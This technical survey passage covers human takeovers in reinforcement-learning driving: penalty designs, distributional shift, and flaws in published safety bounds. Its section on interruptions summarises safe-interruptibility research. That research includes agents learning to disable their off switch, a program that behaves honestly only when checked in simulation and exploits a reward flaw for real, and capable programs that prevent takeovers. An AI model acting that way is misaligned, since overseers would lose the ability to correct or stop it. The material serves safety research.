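Suppose the learner causes 30 takeover steps per drive, down from 32 in the previous round, and the excesses so far add up to 400. The penalty weight is then 50 + 4 − 0.2 = 53.8. If the count drops to 18 in the next round, the formula gives about −7, and the weight is set to zero because it can't be negative. With the simpler update, EGPO succeeded in 67% of test drives instead of 85%. The standard deviations were 10 and 5 percentage points, so the difference is fairly convincing.

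Adjusting the takeover penalty $\lambda$ automatically saves the researcher from guessing how many metres of progress to deduct for each takeover. But the learner must be able to meet the limit on takeovers. If the switch rule is so strict that the teacher drives all the time, nothing the learner does can reduce the takeovers. Peng and colleagues point out that $\lambda$ then grows very large and damages training.

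### Charging for the disagreement

HACO's inventors worry that a tired human will give late or wrong corrections. Their penalty depends on the angle between the learner's action $a_n$ and the human's action $a_h$:

$$C(s,a_n) = 1 - \frac{a_n \cdot a_h}{\lVert a_n \rVert\,\lVert a_h \rVert}.$$

Suppose the human steers left and brakes, with steering at −0.4 and the pedal at −0.3. A learner that proposes −0.3 and −0.4 receives a penalty of only 0.04, while one that steers right and accelerates, with +0.3 and +0.4, receives a penalty of 1.96. The penalty does not depend on the size of an action, so a learner that barely steers or brakes, with −0.03 and −0.04, also receives 0.04.

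HACO applies this penalty only at the first step of a takeover, when the learner's proposed action has just prompted the human to act. A separate critic then passes the penalty back to earlier steps, with the usual discounting. A long takeover therefore adds no more penalty than a short one. This may partly explain why HACO did worse when its supervisor took over less often and for longer, since the learner then received fewer penalties for the same amount of driving.

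TS2C subtracts a fixed amount, $\lambda = 1$, from the reward one step before the teacher is in control. In the example at the road's edge, this correctly penalizes the drift itself, but it lowers the value of drifting only from 41.1 to 40.1, still well above the 34.5 for staying in the lane. Each further step that leads to the teacher being in control subtracts another 1, so about seven such steps in quick succession would cancel the advantage. A learner that needs one short rescue per drive could still get a higher return than one that stays in the lane.

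Xue and colleagues report that the penalty was important for TS2C's performance. They didn't tune $\lambda$, and they warn that other tasks may need a different value to suit the scale of the reward. Their switch rule also limits reliance on the supervisor because it permits few takeovers.

### Penalties for the wrong action

When a constant penalty of 1 replaced the angle-based one, HACO's learner stayed at its starting point throughout the test. The HACO paper attributes this to the timing of human takeovers. Suppose the car drifts to the right and the human reacts slightly late, grabbing the wheel just as the learner is already steering back. The constant penalty would penalize the learner fully for a correct action, while HACO's usual penalty would be close to zero because the human and the learner are both steering left.

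If enough correct actions incur a penalty, the learner starts to treat driving itself as bad, and it can avoid the penalty by staying parked, as in RLIF. HACO has no reward for progress that could outweigh the penalty. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment ran only once, with no reported test of a smaller penalty, so we can't tell how much of the failure came from bad timing and how much from too large a penalty.

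Mistimed or unnecessary takeovers seem to be common. In an experiment in *Q-OIL*, eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. The human's action had a higher value than the robot's, by a reference estimate, in only 52% to 70% of corrections. However, the robot had been making less progress than usual just before the takeovers. A takeover is therefore better evidence about the robot's preceding behaviour than about its action at that moment.

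*Res-HIL* (2026), a method for robot hands, spreads the penalty for a takeover over several steps before it. The last step gets the largest penalty, and earlier steps get progressively smaller ones (for example, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025) because they are less likely to have caused the takeover. Only the first few takeovers in each attempt count, so a clumsy learner doesn't accumulate penalties that outweigh the reward for finishing the task. The method also penalizes failed attempts, which should discourage the learner from standing still.

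Autonomous driving researchers still use takeover penalties. *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) combines them with separate penalties for safety violations and trains more often on the steps where takeovers happened.

A falling takeover rate is weak evidence that a learner is becoming independent, because a learner can also prevent takeovers by standing still. It may not mean less work for people either. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) notes that people may spend less effort taking control but more on demonstrations, labels and audits.

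### Interruptions that should change nothing

Designers add a takeover penalty to make the learner prefer not to be interrupted. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) treated that preference as a danger, because a program could learn to avoid interruptions, for example by disabling its own off switch.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a human has to shut the robot down outside and carry it in, so it earns nothing. The average reward for fetching a box therefore falls to 0.5, less than the reward for sorting, and the robot learns to stay inside. The designers still want it to fetch boxes and never intended the shutdowns as feedback on its work.

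Orseau and Armstrong describe the interrupted program with almost the same formula as the mixed policy:

$$\pi_{\text{int}}(a \mid s) = \theta\,I(s)\,\pi_{\text{sup}}(a \mid s) + \bigl(1 - \theta\,I(s)\bigr)\,\pi_{\text{learner}}(a \mid s).$$

Here $I(s)$ is the probability that the situation calls for an interruption, and $\theta$ is the probability that the program obeys. A learner is *safely interruptible* if, despite many interruptions, its own policy approaches the one that would be best if nobody interrupted it again.

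Whether this happens depends on the critic's target. Two standard algorithms use

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{\text{next}}),$$

where $a_{\text{next}}$ is the action that was actually carried out next. If the supervisor chose it, Sarsa's estimate includes the effect of the interruption. Q-learning uses the best available action whoever was in control, so its estimates converge to the same values with or without interruptions.

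In one of their examples, a program can earn a discounted total of 2 by taking a route through a second state, or 1.8 by staying where it is. If the supervisor interrupts it in the second state at least half the time, the route is worth at most 1.75. Sarsa then learns to stay, while Q-learning still prefers the route, which would be worth 2 without interruptions.

Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with a small change to its target, which should use an action drawn from the learner's own policy instead of the one carried out. EGPO and HACO choose the next action in their targets this way, while TS2C's target is closer to ordinary Sarsa's. A target like ordinary Sarsa's makes the learner avoid interruptions that lower its reward, as in the warehouse, and seek those that raise it, as at the edge of the road.

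### Why the proof doesn't protect EGPO

The guarantee for Q-learning and the modified Sarsa requires the learner to try every action in every state infinitely often. A supervisor who always prevents a certain action makes that impossible. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the learner ignore some interruptions. Under one schedule that meets the conditions of their proof, the learner has a 90% chance of obeying an interruption on its hundredth visit to a state and a 99% chance on its ten-thousandth.

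Those conditions would be unacceptable for a car on a public road. EGPO's teacher overrules every action that fails its test, so the theorem does not apply. The proof also assumes a finite number of states and a separate value estimate for each action in each state, whereas a neural network has to estimate the value of actions that are missing from its training data. EGPO's learner could therefore become reliant on the teacher even though its target has the recommended form.

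Blocked actions are also the main reason it is difficult to combine learning from takeovers with ignoring them. If the supervisor prevents every crash, the reward never reflects the danger of the learner's actions. The takeovers are then the only evidence of that danger, and a learner that ignores them has no evidence to learn from.

### What indifference costs

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the 2016 result to any situation in which the action carried out may differ from the one the program chose. Langlois and Everitt agree that a learner overridden only in training should not learn to rely on being overridden. Their experiments also show that a learner that ignores overrides can go wrong.

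In one test, a supervisor could stop a program from reaching its goal unless the program first disabled its off switch. Q-learning and the modified Sarsa left the switch alone, but ordinary Sarsa disabled it. In a second test, the program could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions would be random. Ordinary Sarsa avoided the whisky, which was the better choice. The other two drank it because they ignored the random actions, just as they ignored interruptions.

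In a third test, the program chose between doing a task in a simulation and doing it for real. Honest work earned 0 in the simulation and 2 for real, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earned 1 in the simulation and 3 for real. Before allowing a real attempt, a supervisor checked how the program would behave in the simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the attempt and the program received a reward of −3.

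- Q-learning and the modified Sarsa kept trying to exploit the flaw for real, and the supervisor kept stopping them.
- Ordinary Sarsa moved to the simulation, where nobody intervened, and exploited the flaw there.
- An evolutionary algorithm, which searches directly for policies with a high total reward, produced a program that worked honestly in the simulation and exploited the flaw for real.

Langlois and Everitt consider the low-scoring Q-learning program arguably preferable, because its failure makes the flaw in the reward obvious. But a learner that never stopped proposing the same blocked action in a car would exhaust its human supervisor, and it would crash the first time it drove alone.

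The two approaches suit different kinds of interruption. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward is already correct, so the learner has nothing to learn about the task from an interruption. That fits a shutdown for rain or maintenance. HACO and EGPO don't penalise collisions, so their learners need takeovers to learn what the supervisor considers dangerous. These learners will also have to work without a supervisor after training, which is a good reason to penalise dependence on one.

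The argument for indifference is stronger when the learner can affect the supervisor. In these driving simulators, the learner can't disconnect the steering wheel or hide a collision, so the worst it can do to avoid a penalty is something like staying still. A more capable program with access to its own off switch could prevent takeovers altogether, and a penalty like those in EGPO, HACO or TS2C would reward it for doing so.

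## Distributional shift between supervised training and acting alone

A learner that has no incentive to cause takeovers can still fail when it acts alone, because takeovers change what its training data contain. This distributional shift has three parts, although papers usually treat it as one problem, and a remedy for one part may not help with the others.

### Three gaps in the training data

Suppose a one-kilometre road has a sharp bend after 200 metres and a roundabout after 500. The learner can't get round the bend yet, so the teacher takes over there on every drive. Most of the replay buffer then comes from beyond the bend, which the learner would never reach by itself. This partly helps, because without the teacher the learner couldn't practise on the roundabout until it had mastered the bend. But it practises from speeds and positions that the teacher set up. When it takes the bend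 alone, it may come out too fast and in the wrong lane.

Takeovers also cut mistakes short. If the supervisor always steers back when the car is 30 centimetres from the edge of the road, the buffer has no examples of driving with two wheels on the verge. When tested alone, the learner may drift a little further than it did in training, and it has no data on how to get back. A supervisor who waits longer provides more useful recoveries but accepts more risk.

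Finally, the critic has to estimate the value of untried actions, as it did in the lorry example. At a junction, the untried action might be pulling out in front of a van, which never happens in training because the human always brakes first. The estimate can be wrong even in a familiar state. Correcting it would keep the car from pulling out, but wouldn't teach the learner what to do once the car is halfway across.

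*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) isolates the problem of untried actions by training two learners on identical batches in the same order, while only one of them chooses the actions that produce the data. The other, passive learner never observes what its own choices would have led to. A policy trained under a supervisor is in the same position as the passive learner whenever the supervisor has control.

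### A bound on the difference between states

Xue and colleagues prove a limit on how much the states in training can differ from those the learner would reach alone. They describe where a policy takes the car by

$$d_\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s),$$

the share of time the car spends in state $s$, with later steps counting for less. The distance between two such distributions, $\lVert d_\pi - d_{\pi'}\rVert_1$, is the sum of the absolute differences over all states. It is 0 if the distributions are identical, 0.2 if they overlap by 90%, and 2 if they have no states in common. The disagreement between teacher and learner in one state, $D(s)$, is the same kind of sum over actions, so it also runs from 0 to 2.

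The proof starts from a known result for any two policies:

$$\lVert d_\pi - d_{\pi'}\rVert_1 \le \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi}\lVert \pi(\cdot\mid s)-\pi'(\cdot\mid s)\rVert_1.$$

To see where the factor comes from, suppose the policies disagree by $\delta$ in every state. After one step, their state distributions can differ by at most $\delta$, after two steps by $2\delta$, and after $t$ steps by $t\delta$. The discounted average of these bounds is $(1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t\, t\,\delta$, which equals $\delta\gamma/(1-\gamma)$.

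Now let the two policies be the mixed policy and the learner. They differ only where the teacher has control:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}} - \pi_{\text{learner}} = T\pi_{\text{sup}} + (1-T)\pi_{\text{learner}} - \pi_{\text{learner}} = T\,(\pi_{\text{sup}}-\pi_{\text{learner}}).$$

Their disagreement in a state is therefore $T(s)D(s)$. Substituting this into the general result gives the theorem:

$$\lVert d_{\text{mix}} - d_{\text{learner}}\rVert_1 \le \frac{\beta\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\text{mix}}}[D(s)], \qquad \beta = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\text{mix}}}[T(s)D(s)]}{\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\text{mix}}}[D(s)]}.$$

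Xue and colleagues call $\beta$ the intervention rate weighted by the policy discrepancy. Teachers tend to take over where they disagree most with the learner, so $\beta$ is usually higher than the plain takeover rate. Suppose the teacher controls 5% of steps, with a disagreement of 1.6 on those steps and 0.2 on the rest. The average disagreement is 0.05 × 1.6 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.27. Takeovers account for 0.08 of it, so $\beta$ is 0.08/0.27, or about 0.30, which is six times the takeover rate.

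A low $\beta$ does not necessarily mean a tight bound. If the disagreement on the other 95% of steps rose from 0.2 to 1.0, $\beta$ would fall to 0.08, but the bound would stay the same. This is because the bound uses the product of $\beta$ and the average disagreement, which equals $\mathbb{E}[T(s)D(s)]$. The bound therefore depends only on how often the teacher takes over and how much the two policies disagree when it does.

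### Putting numbers into the bound

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the multiplier $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is 99, so the bound in the example above is 99 × 0.08, or about 7.9. This is uninformative because the distance can never exceed 2. The bound is informative only if $\beta$ times the average disagreement is below 2/99, or about 0.02.

TS2C's takeover rate of up to 5% will rarely meet this condition. At 5%, the disagreement during takeovers would have to average less than 0.40. If the teacher's and learner's steering are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, their means would have to be within about 0.05 of each other, and a teacher would seldom need to take over for such a small difference. At a difference of 0.3, the tolerance in the lorry example, the disagreement is about 1.7, and the takeover rate would have to be below 1.2%.

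*Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* uses the same theorem to help prove a guarantee for C-HAC, with the policy learned from human takeovers as the teacher, and the same arithmetic applies.

One brief takeover can make the two distributions almost as different as possible, so a large bound isn't always due to a loose proof. Suppose a learner makes one mistake, at step 10, a second into the drive. The teacher corrects it with a single action that the learner would never have chosen, and the learner then drives on safely. Alone, it would have crashed and stayed where it was. Step 10 carries a weight of $0.01 \times 0.99^{10}$, or about 0.009, and the disagreement is 2, so the bound is 99 × 0.009 × 2, or about 1.79. The true distance is also 1.79, out of a maximum of 2, because the supervised and unsupervised cars share no states after step 10, and those later steps carry 89.5% of the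 weight.

The theorem still shows two ways to reduce the bound. It falls in proportion to the takeover rate if the disagreement during takeovers stays the same, and it falls if the learner comes to agree with the teacher in the states where the teacher takes over. In behaviour cloning, $T(s)$ is 1 everywhere, so $\beta$ is 1 and the bound is at its highest for a given average disagreement. But reducing the bound doesn't prove that the actual distance is smaller, and the theorem doesn't cover the critic's errors about untried actions. A small distance also doesn't mean that the learner drives well, because the distance is zero when there is no teacher, even if the car crashes often.

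### Measuring what happens without the supervisor

A direct test is to run one trained policy with and without its supervisor. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) did this with a simulated drone. The supervisor was a *safety filter*, a program that predicts the drone's path and, if an action would break a limit on position, speed or angle, replaces it with the closest safe one. The drone had five seconds to fly a figure of eight and could earn at most 250 points for staying near that course. For some policies, each correction also incurred a penalty equal to its squared size times a weight $\alpha$.

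| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 | 83% |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 213 | 11 | 0.2% |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214 | 31 | 0.2% |
| Filter, α = 10 | 211 | 211 | 0.2% |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202 | 202 | 0.2% |

With a weight of 1, the drone flew best under supervision but lost 85% of its return when the filter was removed. A weight of 10 eliminated the average loss, but results without the filter still had a wide spread of 50 points. A weight of 100 reduced the spread to 19, but the drone followed the path less closely. All the learners broke limits without the filter, even those with high returns, so a policy that keeps its return without the filter is not necessarily safe. The unsupervised learner earned 222 points, but the path runs slightly outside the permitted area, so a drone can earn more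 by ignoring the limits.

The collapse at low weights may be worse than we should expect from EGPO or TS2C. The drone learned with PPO, which needs records of the policy's own choices, so the program stored each proposed action with the outcome of the corrected one. A dangerous proposal was therefore credited with the safe outcome of its correction, as in the braking example. EGPO and TS2C instead store the action the car carried out.

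In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a *shield* blocked risky moves while learners trained on a snake game, and some learners also lost 100 points for every blocked move. Each policy then played 1,000 games without the shield. The learner that had trained without a shield outperformed all the shielded learners, including the penalized ones, and was better at avoiding safety violations. The suggested explanation is that the shielded learners lost points for moves that *could* lead to a violation, while the unshielded learner lost them for moves that led to one immediately. On this account, the penalty was a poor substitute for the consequences that the shield prevented. Takeovers might prepare a learner better because they also demonstrate how to recover.

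The closest evidence for driving is that EGPO's learner eventually matched its teacher when it drove alone, so the shift did not prevent good performance. But Peng and colleagues changed several parts of the method and never varied the shift itself, so we can't tell how much better the learner might have done with different data.

### Withdrawing the supervisor gradually

The supervisor can reduce all three gaps by taking over less, but early in training, a learner that gets less help also has more accidents. The takeover penalties in EGPO and TS2C are partly meant to reduce takeovers. Xue and colleagues attribute EGPO's poor result with the SAC teacher to the large distributional shift caused by frequent takeovers, although they didn't measure the shift.

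Withdrawing supervision gradually delays accidents until the learner is more competent. The supervisor gives full supervision at first, then leaves more and more mistakes uncorrected. In the road's-edge example, the learner would begin to see what happens 20 centimetres from the edge, then 10, and would sometimes have to return on its own.

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, tried this with learners that could see only part of their surroundings. Their shield permits an action only if it can't lead to a state from which safety is no longer guaranteed. Computing the shield requires knowing which events are possible, but not how likely they are. They report that when the shield was disabled slowly, learners came to mimic it and kept the better performance they had gained under it. This result is more encouraging than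 the one from the snake game, but the tasks and shields also differed, so the slow withdrawal may not explain all of the difference.

Carr and colleagues recommend withdrawing the shield when it is too cautious and entering a forbidden state would be unfortunate but not critical. On a public road, an uncorrected mistake may injure someone, so the last stage of withdrawal would have to take place in a simulator or on a closed track, or the supervisor would have to stay.

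### Changing how the learner uses the data

Other remedies change the training but not the takeovers. Conservative critics such as EGPO's lower the estimates for untried actions, so they address only the lack of data on those actions. *Q-OIL* instead adds optimistic bonuses to the critic's targets for steps under human control. These encourage the learner to explore where people have intervened, which could provide some of the missing experience if the supervisor allows the exploration.

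Balanced sampling controls how often takeovers appear in training batches. PVP draws a fixed half of each batch from takeovers, so rare corrections are not swamped by thousands of ordinary steps. If takeovers are frequent, a limit on their share could keep the teacher's driving from dominating the batch. Neither method adds data from states the car never visited.

Likelihood weighting gives a takeover step more influence if the learner might have taken the same action. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* uses it in a method called SRATRL, with the weight

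$$\rho = \operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{learner}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{sup}}(a\mid s)},\; \rho_{\min},\; \rho_{\max}\right).$$

The clip keeps the weight between fixed limits. Suppose the teacher brakes in a state where it brakes 80% of the time and the learner would brake only 20% of the time. The step then has a weight of 0.25 in the critic's and policy's updates. If the learner's probability of braking later rises to 60%, the weight rises to 0.75.

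SRATRL gives the least weight to the corrections that would surprise the learner most, which is nearly the opposite of IWR's extra weight for takeovers. This could make training more stable, but it could also slow learning of the most important corrections.

The weight doesn't correct for the learner's chance of reaching the state either. That would require multiplying the ratios for all the earlier steps. After ten takeover steps with a ratio of 0.25 each, the product is about one in a million, so the data would have almost no influence. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* therefore describes $\rho$ as a way to weight samples, not as an unbiased correction.

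### Combining the remedies: SRATRL

SRATRL trains a simulated car to change lanes on a motorway. The car can move left or right, speed up, slow down or carry on. Its teacher learned in a simpler simulation that rewarded covering distance but not reaching the right lane.

The switch rule depends on the gap to nearby vehicles. A gap of at least 1.2 seconds costs nothing, and a smaller one costs up to 1. At 20 metres a second, for example, a gap of 12 metres is half the required 24 and costs 0.5. If the cost exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the teacher takes over at the next step and drives until the end of the attempt. After every 4,000 steps, the threshold changes by

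$$0.5 \times (\text{reference rate} - \text{recent takeover rate}),$$

within fixed limits. With a reference rate of 5%, a recent takeover rate of 3% raises the threshold by 0.01, while a rate of 25% lowers it by 0.10.

When the takeover rate is above 5%, this rule lowers the threshold, which leads to more takeovers until the learner becomes safer. When the rate is below 5%, the rule raises the threshold and takeovers become even rarer. The takeover rate therefore doesn't settle at 5%. Of the four reference rates tested, from 0.1% to 10%, 5% gave the highest reward.

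The share of takeover steps in each training batch depends on the takeover rate, so it shrinks as the teacher takes over less often. SRATRL also adds a multiple of $\log \pi_{\text{sup}}(a\mid s)$ to the critic's target, which lowers the value of actions the teacher would rarely take. The multiple grows when the learner's safety cost is too high.

The next table shows test results in medium traffic after 500,000 training steps. The cost reflects how often and how closely the car followed or cut in front of others.

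| Version or method | Reward | Cost | Drives with a crash | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRATRL | 47.3 | 0.11 | 1% | 21.8 |
| Without the adaptive threshold | 47.0 | 0.28 | 6% | 19.3 |
| Without the teacher term in the critic | 47.2 | 0.19 | 2% | 21.4 |
| Without likelihood weighting | 47.0 | 0.14 | 5% | 20.1 |
| Without any of the three | 37.3 | 0.75 | 39% | 20.1 |
| EGPO | 44.6 | 0.60 | 3% | 20.7 |
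| Copy of the teacher, trained further | 44.6 | 0.84 | 3% | 20.5 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 43.6 | 1.69 | 8% | 20.8 |
| The teacher | 30.4 | 0.25 | 1% | 18.8 |

Removing any one component barely changed the reward, but removing all three had a large effect, so the components seem to compensate for one another. Likelihood weighting mattered more when the other two were missing, and adding it alone reduced crashes from 39% to 21%. The adaptive threshold had the largest effect on cost, which supports withdrawing supervision gradually. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, since each training run had only 100 test drives and the original table includes no measure of variation.

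SRATRL's advantage was smaller in a test with traffic recorded on an American motorway, where it crashed in 9% of drives, compared with 11% for EGPO and 10% for the copied teacher. The recorded cars could not react to the learner, so some of these crashes might not have happened in real traffic. Still, the result suggests that a change in the surrounding traffic can matter more than the choice between these methods.

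SRATRL probably makes one of the gaps worse, because once the teacher takes over, it drives until the end of the attempt, and the learner never practises carrying on after a dangerous moment. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* suggests finer, step-by-step recovery as a possible improvement. Its experiments don't test the same learner with and without the teacher, so the lower crash rates can't show how much of the shift remains.

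### Leaving the supervisor in place

If the supervisor stays after training, the learner can keep acting under the conditions it trained in. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues recommend keeping the supervisor for their drone, even when training includes a penalty for corrections. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls using the same filter in training and deployment critical to its method, because the robot learns to avoid unnecessary corrections by that particular filter.

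*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that, given enough training, a policy can learn with a safety filter in place, without taking the filter into account, and still perform as well as one trained with the safety constraints in mind. The result applies to the policy and filter together, so it doesn't imply that the policy would be safe without the filter.

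A human can't keep supervising every car, but a teacher program could if the car's computer can run both policies. The car would then depend on the teacher for as long as it was in use, including in situations where the teacher is wrong.

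## How the teacher's quality limits safety and performance

A poor teacher can fail to prevent accidents during training and can keep the learner from surpassing the teacher. Mathematical bounds exist for both effects, but most apply only to the mixed policy that drives during training, not to the learner driving alone.

### Accidents during training

Let $p$ be the highest probability, in any state, that the teacher's next action is unsafe. For EGPO's likelihood rule, Peng and colleagues state the bound

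$$V_{\text{fail}} \le \frac{p}{1-\gamma}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\eta} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}K\right).$$

$V_{\text{fail}}$ is the expected number of unsafe actions the mixed policy takes in a drive, with later actions counting for less. The threshold $\eta$ is the lowest density at which the teacher accepts an action, and $K$ is the width of the widest set of accepted actions.

Suppose the teacher takes an unsafe action at most once in 10,000 steps and its steering has a standard deviation of 0.1. At $\eta = 0.05$, it accepts any steering action within 0.30 of its own average, so $K$ is 0.6. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is 0.01 × (1 + 20 + 59.4), or about 0.80. The bound for the teacher alone is 0.01, so the mixed policy could fail up to 80 times as often without exceeding its bound. Raising $\eta$ to 0.5, a much stricter threshold, only lowers the bound to 0.43, but halving the teacher's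 failure rate halves the bound.

The 1 in the brackets covers the teacher's own failures. The other two terms cover the learner's accepted actions, which may be unsafe immediately or may lead to states where the teacher fails later. The term $1/\eta$ arises because the teacher gives every accepted action a density of at least $\eta$. If the unsafe accepted actions cover a width of $w$, the teacher chooses one of them with probability at least $\eta w$. This probability can't exceed $p$, so $w$ is at most $p/\eta$.

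The proof then treats $w$ as an upper limit on the learner's probability of choosing an unsafe action, which is wrong if the learner's actions fall in a narrow range. Suppose that steering more than 0.28 to the right is unsafe, and the teacher does so 0.26% of the time. A learner that always steers 0.29 to the right is always unsafe, yet the rule accepts its action because the teacher's density there is 0.06, above the threshold of 0.05. Under the proof's bound, the learner's risk would be at most 0.0026/0.05, or about 5%.

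The theorem holds for a finite list of actions, where no probability can exceed 1. For continuous steering, it needs an upper limit on the learner's density. If that density never exceeds 4, roughly the teacher's peak, the term 20 becomes 80. The last term becomes 99, since the learner's probabilities add up to at most 1 whatever the width $K$. The corrected bound is 1.8.

The assumption about $p$ is also demanding because it applies in every state, so the theorem is informative only if the teacher can rescue the car from any of them. When a car travelling at full speed is two metres from a lorry, no teacher can prevent the collision, so $p$ would have to be 1 and the bound would be useless.

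*Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* adapts the proof to a human supervisor by adding a term $\kappa$ for unsafe actions that the human fails to stop:

$$V_{\text{fail}} \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(p + \kappa + \frac{\gamma p}{1-\gamma}K\right).$$

The published theorem mistakenly has $p^2$ in the last term, where the preceding line of the proof has $p$. With $p = 0.0001$, $K = 1$ and a human who misses nothing, the bound should be 1.0, but the published version gives 0.01. The proof also makes the same assumption about the learner's density as EGPO's proof.

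### Staying close to the teacher's return

Xue and colleagues bound the mixed policy's return as well as its accidents. They first analyse a rule that gives the teacher control when the learner is too unlikely to take the teacher's actions. If $J$ is the expected discounted return of a drive, their theorem is

$$\bigl|J(\pi_{\text{mix}}) - J(\pi_{\text{sup}})\bigr| \le \frac{\sqrt{2}\,(1-\beta)R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{H - \varepsilon}.$$

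Here $\beta$ is the takeover rate weighted by disagreement, $R_{\max}$ is the highest reward for one step, $H$ is the average entropy (randomness) of the teacher's actions, and $\varepsilon$ is the rule's threshold. The proof in the appendix is meant for this version of the statement. The main text mistakenly has the teacher's return in place of the mixed policy's, which makes the statement trivially true.

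The theorem gives both a lower and an upper bound on the return of the training data. A good teacher guarantees data with a high return, but a poor teacher seems to keep the return close to its own. The learner keeps control only if its action probabilities are similar to the teacher's, and small differences in actions can change the return only by a limited amount.

The entropy has the wrong sign, however. The proof measures the difference between the policies by

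$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{sup}}}\bigl[\log \pi_{\text{sup}}(a\mid s) - \log \pi_{\text{learner}}(a\mid s)\bigr].$$

The average of the first logarithm is $-H$, so the square root should contain $-H - \varepsilon$. Xue and colleagues say that a more random teacher lets the two returns differ more. With the corrected sign, a more random teacher brings the returns closer together at a given threshold, because varied actions are harder for a learner to match.

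Even after this correction, the bound is too loose to show that a poor teacher holds the learner back. Suppose the teacher and learner both steer with a standard deviation of 0.1, their averages differ by 0.1, and the car can gain at most one metre per step. The expression above is then 0.5. If we leave out $1-\beta$, the bound is 10,000 in either direction, while the highest possible discounted return is 100. The two averages would have to be within 0.001 of each other for the bound to fall below 100. The slow-car example, in which the teacher cancels every attempt to overtake, is better evidence of the problem than this theorem.

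### A lower limit without an upper one

TS2C's value rule has a lower limit on return but no upper one, and its proof is short. Let the *loss* of an action be $V^{\text{sup}}(s) - Q^{\text{sup}}(s,a)$, the return given up by taking that action once and then letting the teacher drive. If the mixed policy controls only the first step of a drive, the expected return is the teacher's return minus the loss at that step. If it also controls the second step, we subtract $\gamma$ times the loss there. Continuing to the end of the drive gives

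$$J(\pi_{\text{mix}}) = J(\pi_{\text{sup}}) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{mix}}}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\bigl(V^{\text{sup}}(s_t) - Q^{\text{sup}}(s_t,a_t)\bigr)\right].$$

When the teacher is in control, the average loss is zero, because $V^{\text{sup}}$ is the average of $Q^{\text{sup}}$ over the teacher's actions. When the learner is in control, the switch rule keeps the average loss at or below $\varepsilon$. The total is therefore at most $\varepsilon + \gamma\varepsilon + \gamma^2\varepsilon + \dots$, and so

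$$J(\pi_{\text{mix}}) \ge J(\pi_{\text{sup}}) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

The main text of the paper multiplies the last term by $1-\beta$, which makes the guarantee look stronger. The proof doesn't justify taking this factor outside the expectation, because $\beta$ weights takeovers by how much the policies disagree, not by the losses. The plain takeover rate, discounted over time, could replace $\beta$ in the factor. In the earlier example, where the takeover rate is 5% and $\beta$ is 0.30, this would reduce the last term by about 5% instead of 30%. The appendix safely restates the theorem without the factor.

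With the published settings of $\varepsilon = 1.2$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the mixed policy's return can be up to 120 below the teacher's. For comparison, EGPO's car averaged 27.5 km/h in MetaDrive, or 0.76 metres per step. At that speed, even an endless drive would have a discounted return of only 0.76/0.01, or about 76. The bonus for arriving adds little when it is hundreds of steps away. (The returns of 300 to 400 in earlier tables are totals without discounting.)

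The theorem therefore allows the mixed policy to lose everything the teacher would have earned. The threshold permits a loss of 1.2 per step and driving earns 0.76, so a parked car would satisfy the bound. TS2C's reward also includes a term for speed, so its returns would be somewhat higher, but the bound would exclude standing still only if the teacher earned more than 1.2 per step on average. Guaranteeing 90% of a return of 76 would require a threshold of about 0.076.

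The proof also uses the teacher's true values, while the program uses estimates from ten critics. If the estimate of every loss is 0.5 too low, the guarantee weakens by another 50. Xue and colleagues report that changing $\varepsilon_1$, the threshold on loss, had little effect on performance, although the graph they cite appears to vary the other threshold. TS2C's good results must come from how the learner and critics behave in practice, because the theorem is also consistent with very bad results.

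### Paying for collisions

Xue and colleagues extend the theorem to collisions by subtracting $w$ points from the reward for each one. If $C$ is the expected discounted number of collisions, a policy's combined return is $J - wC$. Applying the value theorem to this combined return and rearranging gives

$$C(\pi_{\text{mix}}) \le C(\pi_{\text{sup}}) + \frac{\varepsilon}{w(1-\gamma)} + \frac{J(\pi_{\text{mix}}) - J(\pi_{\text{sup}})}{w}.$$

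The published proof adds the collision term where it should subtract it, but subtracting it gives the same kind of result, again without the factor $1-\beta$.

With $\varepsilon = 1.2$, the middle term allows up to 120 extra collisions when $w = 1$ and up to 1.2 when $w = 100$. Reducing it to 0.1 would require a weight of 1,200, and any action that raised the expected number of collisions by more than 0.001 would then trigger the rule. The critics would have to estimate accident risks to within a tenth of a percentage point, which is difficult for networks that have seen few accidents.

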